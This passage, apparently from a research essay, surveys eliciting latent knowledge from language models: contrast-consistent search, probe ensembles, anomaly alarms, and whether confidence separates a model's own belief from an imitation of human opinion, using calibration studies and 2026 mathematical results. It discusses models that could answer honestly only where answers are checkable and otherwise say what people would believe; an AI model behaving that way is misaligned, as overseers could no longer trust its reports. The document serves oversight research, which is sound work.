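Canavan and colleagues also combined 128 or 256 probes into ensembles, hoping that at least some of the probes would respond to the truth. In one version, they added the probes one by one, reversing any that disagreed with the running total on most questions. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political distraction but not a similar one in a task about offensive comments, where the methods tended to detect general toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content. This is unsurprising, because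 agreement among probes shows only that they respond to something in common, which could as easily be toxicity as truth.

Researchers can add a penalty for wrong answers on labelled easy questions to the CCS loss on hard ones, or use the easy labels to decide how much weight each probe in an ensemble gets. Canavan and colleagues tried both methods, which helped sometimes but not reliably. Easy labels can exclude only features that get easy questions wrong. Comparisons of numbers don't involve politics, so a probe can answer them perfectly and still sort political statements by party. Easy questions closer to the hard ones should work better, although an imitation of a well-informed person would answer those correctly too.

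**Flagging any objection.** Another commenter suggested not choosing between the candidates at all. For a given situation x, such as the state of the diamond's vault, one would compute

alarm(x) = the highest consistency of any feature that classifies x differently from cases that are obviously fine.

If the feature for what people believe indicates that the diamond is safe but the feature for the model's own belief indicates that it is gone, the alarm is high, and nobody needs to know which feature is which. As long as the search includes the model's own belief, the alarm can't miss a problem reflected in that belief. The drawback is false alarms when people would wrongly see a problem.

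This proposal needs a short list even more than Burns's does. Half of the eight probes in the three-fact example classify C as false, whatever C is, so with unrestricted directions the alarm would always sound. The proposal's author suggested excluding uninteresting features by their salience or simplicity, but Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that this filter would not remove political leaning. The method is also better suited to stopping risky actions than to answering questions. For example, it could not tell a mathematician whether a conjecture is true.

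Mallen and colleagues tested a related alarm that doesn't search for a truth feature in each new case. They recorded how probes on all the layers responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the responses to a new question differed from that pattern. Without any examples of Bob's behaviour, the best versions distinguished his hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average score of 0.95. The scores were mostly lower on sets of questions where the model had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so the alarm probably responds to more than the name. But it detects a change in how the model works, so it would miss a human simulator that had worked the same way since training began.

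Another suggestion from the discussions is to examine how the model computes each candidate feature. If one feature depends on parts of the network that represent people and their opinions, and another doesn't, the second is more likely to be the model's own estimate. This would respond to Farquhar and colleagues' request for evidence without requiring answers to the hard questions. But it assumes that a model works out what is true separately from what people think. If the model forms its estimates largely by weighing what different authors would say, both features will depend on the same parts.

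## Second point of dispute: whether confidence shows knowledge

Suppose the search has successfully narrowed the candidates to two features, K and L. Researchers set the scale of both on easy questions, then read them on 100 questions that nobody can settle. Both features give every question a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, so both have a confidence of 0.90. K is right on 90 of the questions, while L is right on 50, about what random guessing would achieve.

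The confidence test scores K and L equally, and it would choose L if L's probabilities were 0.97 and 0.03. A few known answers would separate them. If their mistakes are unrelated, K and L disagree on about 50 of the questions, and K is right on 45 of those. If five of these disagreements are picked at random, the chance that K is right on most of them is more than 99%, and about ten questions picked at random from the full set would include five disagreements. Until a few answers are known, the researchers have to assume that a feature is confident on hard questions only when it has information about them. They can test that assumption on other questions, where they know the answer or know that there isn't one.

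### Maths solutions and political values

The most direct test is the last of the three stress tests by Canavan and colleagues. They mixed proposed solutions to school maths problems with political claims about values, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions a high score, incorrect ones a low score, and political claims, which are neither true nor false, a score in between. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

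Canavan and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each method judged the maths. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If two correct solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a method can have a perfect AUROC and still be far too confident.

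The second measure, relative confidence, compares how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of claim. Let G be the scores on maths, P the scores on politics, and μ the average of each. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when half come from each kind. A method that confidently accepts some maths solutions and confidently rejects others has a large Var(G), and one that is unsure about politics has a small Var(P). The table shows the result for some invented political scores when half of the maths scores are +1 and half are −1.

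| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence on maths |
|---|---|
| all 0 | 100% |
| half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| half +2, half −2 | 20% |
| all +2 | 33% |

If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, the result is 50%, which means the method is as confident about values as about arithmetic. Multiplying all of a method's scores by the same number does not change the result, so this measure avoids the scale problem that affects direct comparisons between two probes.

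Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If a method's maths and political scores had the same average, this means its political scores were spread more than four-fifths as widely as its maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly sorted the claims by subject, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly labels its own examples, failed in the most telling way. The model judged the maths well but, according to Canavan and colleagues' online summary, ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. It was highly and similarly confident on both subjects, although only its confidence on the maths reflected knowledge rather than opinion.

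Canavan and colleagues did better with a probe trained with labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. Such a probe could just learn to recognise politics, so this result doesn't show that the model represents its own uncertainty.

They acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods sorted by subject because the two kinds of text were so different. They also didn't test weak-to-strong methods or methods that retrain the whole model. Burns could add that he would never choose these questions, since people have opinions on them and they have no true answer. The result still counts against the assumption that a feature will indicate uncertainty when there is nothing to know. A cleaner test would keep the subject the same, for example by using maths problems that leave out a number needed for the answer.

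*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports something similar for ordinary answers in words. Some of its questions don't make clear who or what they are about. The models stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer these questions. They expressed doubt in 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

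### From easy questions to unsolved ones

Confidence could still be good evidence if calibration on easy questions carried over to hard ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave some reason to hope that it does. The study tested pretrained models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, even on TruthfulQA. The match was worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models tended not to choose it.

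They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on trivia, which the models had been trained on. On other tasks, the predictions still had some ability to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't (AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for programming and 0.62 for school maths problems), but they were often poorly calibrated and mostly underconfident. After training on three more kinds of task, the predictions for school maths problems became overconfident instead, although their calibration improved overall. So confidence scores that are accurate for one set of questions can be wrong for another, and it is hard to predict whether they will be too high or too low.

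Kadavath and colleagues point out that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". People knew the answers to all the questions in the study.

Michael and colleagues found that more recent models were overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is a particular problem for the confidence test. If a probe behaves like the models' stated probabilities, researchers who calibrate it on easy questions will find it underconfident and scale its confidence up. That would make it even more overconfident on the hard questions, where they need it.

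The hardest questions in this literature are unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each. The same model family then worked on the conjectures for almost three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues left out 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were faulty, and had each solution checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

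| Stated chance of solving it | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |
| **All** | **87** | **61.7%** | **10.3%** |

By its own estimates, the model should have solved about 54 of the problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, so it tended to rate the problems it solved higher than the ones it didn't. Its high ratings often came from spotting structure it could use, but it also repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a proof.

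The way the model chose the problems probably made the gap larger. Even if a model's estimates are right on average, the problems it rates above 50% will include a disproportionate share of the overestimates. The confidence test also favors overestimates, because it picks the candidate with the highest confidence. The longer the list of candidates, the more likely that candidate's confidence is inflated.

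However, the model estimated its chance of finding a proof, not the chance that the conjecture was true, and one can be nearly certain of a conjecture without having any idea how to prove it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a model's confidence in its own ability than about its confidence that a statement is true, which is what Burns wants to read.

The ranking is useful for deciding which problems to attempt, or which answers to trust once researchers have picked a feature. It is less useful for picking the feature, because the AUROC compares questions with each other for a single set of scores, whereas the confidence test compares the average confidence of two features on the same questions. The ranking is also not always reliable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but that their ratings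 of the other tasks barely tracked their own success.

### How post-training changes confidence

Khaitan and colleagues tested a finished product. Burns had in mind a model trained to predict text, and there is a theoretical reason to expect better calibration at that stage. Kalai and colleagues consider all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. Multiply those probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. If L is the training loss, then

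|model's total probability for this group − group's true share of texts| = |dL/ds| at s = 1.

A slightly smaller s would lower the loss if the model gives the group too much probability, and a slightly larger s would lower it if the model gives too little. Training should already have made such a simple adjustment, so the difference should be near zero. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

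But this argument is about how well a model matches text. If 70% of the texts that answer some question give the popular wrong answer, a well-calibrated predictor of text will assign that answer a probability of 70%. For a question beyond human competence, the training text contains no settled answers for the model to match. So the good calibration of pretrained models supports the confidence test less than it appears to.

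Some of the overconfidence that post-training causes is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained on human ratings and found them badly overconfident, but raising the "temperature" of the probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a choice between two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no such correction could undo.

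Developers now train much more heavily with rewards for correct answers, which should push models towards overconfidence. Suppose a model has good reason to think answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If it picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always picks A, it is right with probability 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of writing A towards 1, although the evidence for A hasn't changed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) treats overconfidence as a structural consequence of this kind of training for the same general reason: nothing in the reward encourages the model to keep its probabilities spread out.

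Developers can add a reward for calibration during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while adding such a reward improved it, even on kinds of questions not used in training. But the improvement can be shallow. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models often kept stating the same few confidence values and learned only to use them in different proportions. This brought average confidence closer to average accuracy but did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A calibration reward also requires knowing which answers are right, so developers can't apply it to questions people cannot answer.

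A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in an answer of their own than in the identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so at least the extra confidence doesn't come from knowledge about the question.

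### Stated doubt and internal estimates

What models say is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). This may not matter for the method Burns proposed, which reads a model's activations instead of its words.

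Probes on a model's activations are better calibrated than the confidence the model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before answering) that stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer. A linear probe on its activations at the point where the answer begins was well calibrated across four tests of factual knowledge. The paper then describes fine-tuning a model to state the probe's number instead of its own. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the stated probability.

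These results make it plausible that a model has a better estimate than the one it states. However, the probes got their scale from examples of right and wrong answers, which nobody can supply for questions whose answers are unknown. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also applies here, because the signal a probe reads may not be a belief that the model uses.

The signal may not be specific to the model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict from the question alone whether one of them, Llama 3 70B, would answer it correctly. Llama 3 predicted this correctly in 77.6% of cases and Qwen 2.5 72B in 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the right ones. A record of which questions a model had already got right helped most.

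A probe does seem to do slightly better with a model's own activations than with another model's, at least on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues, who had found no advantage on standard tests, looked again at only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The probe on the model's own activations won by about 5% on factual questions but had no advantage on maths. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022 with two models trained on different text. Each model's estimate of its own chance of answering correctly was about six percentage points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could, for example 46.3% against 40.8%.

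These probes therefore probably measure mostly the general difficulty of a question, which any capable model can estimate. This is a problem for the confidence test, which would use questions too difficult for people to answer. If internal confidence mainly follows general difficulty, the model might appear unsure of its own belief on these questions even when that belief is right, and the test would find nothing. The maths results are more worrying here because many of the possible questions beyond human competence are mathematical.

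### Whose doubt a model repeats

A model's confidence could also be an imitation of people's confidence. People write "it is still unclear whether" about some questions and "obviously" about others, and a model that predicts text well will learn which phrase goes with which questions.

Models can reproduce experts' doubt to some extent. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts rate their confidence in many statements as low, medium, high or very high. Given four examples, GPT-4 chose the right label for 47% of a test set, compared with 36.3% for three people without expertise. Models were much better at telling the levels apart for a report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than for two later ones. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 0.435 and 0.189 respectively, on a scale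 where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. This suggests that the models partly remembered the labels, although the reports also cover different topics. These are old models, but the experiment makes it likely that models have a feature for experts' confidence, which they would need to imitate expert opinion.

It doesn't show that the model's own confidence follows the experts'. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing this by asking three models to answer as various people, such as an expert or a layman. The models' stated confidence changed to fit the stereotype, while their accuracy stayed the same. Stated confidence is evidently in part an imitation of how sure such a person would sound. But the prompts asked for imitation, so the result leaves open what models do when nobody assigns them a role.

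*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) studied models' decisions instead of asking them how confident they were. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible as a team. A model that can use its own confidence should pass the questions it is unsure of to its teammate. Ackerman compared these decisions with the models' earlier performance on the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length.

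Many of the models did use some internal signal, and newer ones used it more. The link was weak. Passing on a question had a correlation of at most 0.3 with having got it wrong before, and of almost 0.5, in the best case, with the spread of the model's earlier probabilities. Ackerman also asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Those estimates, together with the visible signs of difficulty, often predicted the decisions at least as well as the model's own confidence did. Such signs misled some models, which passed more often on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those.

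Ackerman's game comes closest to testing whether models copy human doubt, but it compares models with the general public, not with experts. None of these studies measured a model's confidence, the experts' confidence and the model's accuracy on the same questions. The blog posts that Wen and colleagues used would suit a first attempt at this, because readers could identify the male author only 60% of the time, while the model could do so about 80% of the time. The model's confidence on these posts would be following human doubt if it averaged near 60%, and the model's own accuracy if it averaged near 80%.

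### When training rewards confidence

Suppose that a model's confidence did come from knowledge. Developers could still destroy its value as evidence by training for it. One popular method is entropy minimization, which rewards a model for being sure of its answers, whatever they are. For a yes-or-no question with a probability p of "yes", the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.29 at p = 0.95 or 0.05, and 0 at complete certainty in either direction. Like the confidence loss in CCS, it does not depend on which answer is true.

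The effect on a single question follows from the formula. Write p as σ(z), where z is the log-odds. If one uses natural logarithms, the slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p).

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero without changing its sign. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If training changes each probability separately, they all move towards 1 and the confidence rises from 0.2 to nearly 1, but the model is still right on only 60 questions.

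In a real network the questions share the same weights, so training on one can change the answer to another, which is how the method can also improve accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and got better results on five tests of maths and science. It also warns that a model can be confidently wrong, and that poor calibration could make the method "fail catastrophically". A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), says the method is informative only if the model already gives reasonable probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. The survey adds that the training may eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning.

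The confidence test also depends on the second condition, so successfully training a model to be confident cannot show that the condition holds on questions without known answers. Such training makes the problem worse, because high confidence could then come either from evidence or from being rewarded for exaggerating a slight initial lean. At the extreme, it would favour something like the random-seed reporter, which is always certain. The extra loss in weak-to-strong training raises the same concern, since it trains a student to agree with its own verdicts.

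These methods reward confident outputs, but they might leave an internal estimate intact. The calibrated probe on the overconfident reasoning model is some evidence of this, at least where labels are available to find the estimate. Researchers could also take their readings from a copy of the model saved before this training. But much of what current models can do in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, so the earlier copy may lack the knowledge the researchers are looking for. In that case, the model gained the knowledge only through training that also raised its confidence.

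## Third point of dispute: what happens on questions answered later

Some questions that nobody can settle today will have known answers within a year. A commenter on Burns's 2022 post suggested collecting undecided scientific statements that should soon be resolved and having CCS predict the outcomes. Researchers would record what each candidate feature indicates for each statement, then grade the candidates once the answers are known. Burns had written that the lack of good tests was the bottleneck for showing that CCS could recover superhuman knowledge.

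Questions answered later would provide the closest thing to a real trial of the confidence test, because the people choosing the questions wouldn't know the answers either. The answers would have to be missing from the model's training text. A feature that represents human opinion would lose marks only on questions where people turned out to be wrong or had no opinion, so a trial in which all the experts' guesses came true would reveal little.

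### Hard to solve, easy to check

Researchers can also make questions whose answers only they know, for example by multiplying two prime numbers and publishing the product. If the product is 8,051, it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so one of its prime factors must leave a remainder of 1 and the other a remainder of 3. The researchers can then ask whether the smaller factor is the one that leaves a remainder of 3.

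Someone who hasn't found the factors has almost no reason to lean either way, so a feature for human opinion should be near 0.5. The factors are 83 and 97, and 83 is 4 × 20 + 3, so the answer is yes. Anyone given the factors can confirm this with one multiplication. If the researchers multiplied two primes of 300 digits each, nobody else could find the factors by any publicly known method. The researchers can also make sure that half of the answers are "yes", which avoids the trouble CCS has with unbalanced questions. They would need numbers that the model can factor but the human judges can't, because if the model couldn't factor them either, both features would stay near 0.5.

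A good result would show that the search can find a confident and correct feature where people have no opinion, but it might not carry over to questions without a check. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct factors, so a model could learn to give the answer that passes the check when there is one and the answer people would believe when there isn't. This policy agrees with honesty on every factoring question, so asking more of them wouldn't distinguish the two. Factoring also uses only familiar arithmetic, so a human-style reporter would be as confident and correct as an honest one.

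Some research problems have the same form. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials can be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the counterexample was hard to find, but that mathematicians can check it with pen and paper because it consists only of some polynomials.

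Proof checkers extend this to problems whose solutions are too long to check by hand. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, written in the proof language Lean. The models resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per attempt. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve their results on 100 randomly chosen conjectures, so what they lacked was probably not in the literature.

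These conjectures would suit Burns's purpose better than famous ones. Adamczewski thinks most have received little attention, so there is little expert opinion for a model to imitate. Researchers could read the candidate features before the models start work and use Lean to grade them afterwards. However, whoever proposed each conjecture presumably expected it to be true, and a model could imitate that expectation.

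### Predicting experiments

The most encouraging evidence for Burns comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired each of 200 recent abstracts with an altered version that reported a different result, and the task was to pick the original. Each model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. The size of the difference in perplexity between the two versions measured the model's confidence.

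Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on a question were counted. On two-answer questions, a perfectly calibrated feature has an average confidence of 2 × accuracy − 1. A calibrated feature as accurate as the models would have an average confidence of 0.63, and one as accurate as a typical expert would have 0.27. In this case, the confidence test would select the more accurate feature, as Burns hoped.

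A feature for the experts' *combined* opinion would be harder to beat. If nine experts each had a 63.4% chance of being right on every question and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the models. Real experts share some mistakes, so their majority would probably be right less often than that.

The pattern of difficulty suggests that the models weren't simply predicting the experts. Question difficulty for a model and for people had an average correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models, though noise in the human scores may have lowered the first figure. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods too, not just spotting clumsy edits.

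Luo and colleagues sorted the answers into equal-sized groups by confidence and found that accuracy rose with confidence for the experts and for every model. They call this calibration, but the models' confidence was measured as a difference in perplexity, which isn't a probability, so the result shows only that confidence helps to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

It is also unclear whether the models had anything like a belief about the result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on this test. Apparently a model can learn the regularities that link methods to results without reading sentences in the order people write them. Those regularities are still useful information about the world, but a search that relies on sentences ending in "yes" and "no" might not find them.

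Models did worse at predicting research on AI itself. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models had to predict which of two research ideas would work better on a set of standard tests. Frontier models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The paper treats this as a failure to draw out what the models can do.

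Another possibility is that the models had no estimate to draw out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on the outcomes of past comparisons did as well as frontier models or better. Such training could either uncover a model's existing estimate or teach it a new one. If a handful of examples were enough, the model would be more likely to have had the estimate already. The outcomes came from a public website that has since closed, so newer models may have read some of them, and their forecasts would then partly test memory.

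### Unsolved problems and the order in which they fall

Collections of unsolved questions seem ideal for trying out the confidence test, except that someone has to grade the answers. *UQ* (2025), which assesses language models on unsolved questions, includes instructions for a model that judges the answers. The judge first works out at least part of a solution, compares the proposed answer with it, and rejects any answer that merely states that the problem is open. This may be a sensible way to find promising answers for people to examine, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading would accept the wrong answer, so its approval isn't the independent answer the trial needs.

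*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen mathematics papers. OpenAI's models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these proposals passed review by a language model. No experts checked them. If the proposals are mostly right, a feature that imitates the people who made the conjectures would be wrong on more than half of the resolved ones.

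Grading only the resolved conjectures would exaggerate how often mathematicians are wrong, because a false conjecture may need only one counterexample while a true one needs a proof. Suppose that 80 out of 100 conjectures are true, and that models disprove half of the false ones but prove only a tenth of the true ones. They would resolve 18 in total, 10 false and 8 true. People who believed all 100 would be right on only 44% of the resolved conjectures, but on 80% of the full list. A trial that graded features as soon as answers arrived would be biased against the human candidate for the same reason.

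Keeping known answers out of such a trial is also difficult. When Khaitan and colleagues audited the 100 conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had listed as open, they found that it had wrongly included five that mathematicians had already solved. For two others, the model's answers were correct only because the researchers had left conditions out of their wording. Lean accepted both because it checks the statement as written, so someone also has to check that the statement matches the intended question.

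### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

The best cases for separating imitation from truth are those where experts were confident and wrong. October 2026 produced several.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the underlying algorithm.

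The improvement is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², before counting the enormous constants that make the new method impractical. So a feature that marks "3SUM takes roughly n² steps" as true would still be right, while one that marks the exact hypothesis as true would be wrong. Researchers who read a feature on such a question need to choose carefully which statement they give the model.

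Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that any method for solving 3-SAT must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method is faster than the hypothesis allowed but still far too slow to bear on whether P equals NP.

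William Gasarch, who ran the polls about P and NP, had written a note on all three hypotheses about two years earlier. The note, by then out of date, was published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and describes each hypothesis as widely believed. Gasarch gave himself a score of one out of four, counting the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate.

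Other results that year agreed with expert opinion. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the conjecture's proof ruled out a class of quantum speedups that most researchers hadn't believed in. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP also confirmed what complexity theorists expected.

| Statement | Expected beforehand | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM takes about n² steps (exact hypothesis) | true | false |
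| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps (exact hypothesis) | true | false |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | true | false |
| Unique Games Conjecture | true (Gasarch's view) | true |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | true | true |
| VP ≠ VNP | true | true |

Suppose a feature for expert opinion had given each of the six statements a probability of 0.95. Its confidence would be 0.90 on every statement, and it would be right on three. Its average squared error would be about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a feature that gave 50% every time, yet the confidence test would still select it over the 50% feature. These cases show that expert confidence can lead the test to select the less accurate feature on real questions. They don't show how often experts are wrong, because they are famous cases chosen after the answers were known.

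VP ≠ VNP is much less useful for the trial, because a model that had worked out the answer and a model that copied complexity theorists would both have answered "true".

### What each feature should have said about 3SUM

The experts' feature should have been close to 0 in September 2026 for the statement "some method solves 3SUM with an exponent below 2". The model's own belief is harder to specify because it depends on the evidence the model had. The table gives invented readings, with the experts' probability at 0.05 and their confidence at 0.90.

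| The model's situation | Its probability | Its confidence | Result of the confidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had already worked out the method | 0.97 | 0.94 | picks the belief, narrowly |
| It saw weaknesses in the experts' case | 0.30 | 0.40 | picks the experts |
| It relied on the experts | 0.05 | 0.90 | cannot separate them |

The middle row was a reasonable position. Gasarch's note gives a structural reason to believe that P and NP differ: a fast method for one suitable problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. He regretted having no similar reason to believe the 3SUM hypothesis, which rested mostly on people having tried and failed to find a faster method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also point out that fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths had long been known in some more powerful theoretical models of computing.

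A model that weighed this evidence could have been less sure than the experts without knowing the algorithm. But the second clue would have misled it on 3-SAT. Alman and Vassilevska Williams noted that nobody knew of similar results for the general version of that problem. They suggested that refuting the hypotheses about it might need other techniques, but OpenAI refuted them within the month.

There seems to be no record of the probability any model gave these hypotheses before October. The closest evidence comes from tests that Vassilevska Williams ran afterwards on two public Claude models. She gave them a former student's notes on an approach they had abandoned, and the older papers it needed, and forbade them to use the internet. Both models found the key algorithm after two prompts. When she then asked whether it refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, both worked out that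 it did, but doubted their findings because the conclusion would be so surprising. Without the notes, each model failed at the first step in all three of its attempts, and one wrote that it didn't think a refutation existed along that route.

This could be imitation of the experts, but it could equally be good judgment. Suppose that a model gives the fast method a 2% chance of existing. Suppose also that it would produce a convincing argument 90% of the time if the method exists, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After producing such an argument, it should put the probability at

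(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

A model should still think the method probably doesn't exist until it has checked the argument further. The tests also recorded only what the models wrote, in a few runs, and the prompts came from someone who already knew the answer. Researchers would have to read the models' activations during such a run to see whether an internal estimate had moved further than the written one.

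Experts didn't all agree either. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had told many of her students so. A feature for what most experts say and one for what she would say could have given opposite answers on those conjectures.

### Belief at a glance and belief after long work

An Anthropic employee had asked the model that found the 3SUM algorithm to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, working without human input in a session of 16 million output tokens (the word fragments that models write).

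A probe applied before that session might well have found only the experts' opinion, and that could have been an accurate reading of what the model believed. The discovery therefore isn't evidence that earlier activations contained the answer. CCS reads the activations from a single pass over a sentence, so it measures what the model can conclude in that pass. Much of what current models achieve in mathematics comes from working for hours or weeks, during which their estimates can change.

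Such a session could help separate the two features. Researchers could pause it at intervals, show the model the statement about 3SUM, and read both candidate features. The model's belief should move towards "true" as the work succeeds. A feature for what experts would say should stay near "false", as long as it represents experts who haven't seen the work. A feature for the opinion of an expert following the work would move along with the model's belief, because that expert would change their mind too.

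In mathematics, long work usually ends in a proof, and then nobody needs a probe to know whether the answer is right, even if no person understands the proof. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, along with 371 other results, it included a Lean certificate. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of these proofs yet.

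The confidence test would matter more when a model works for a long time and reaches a conclusion without a proof. A model might spend weeks studying whether a new drug is safe and produce an argument too long for anyone to follow. Its activations at the end would reflect that work, and researchers would want to know whether its stated conclusion matched its own estimate. Success on mathematical questions that the model judged at a glance would give them only indirect evidence about this.

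### Chess knowledge that people could learn

Game-playing systems offer knowledge that cannot have come from human authors. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from it that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating the concepts, and all four got better at solving them.

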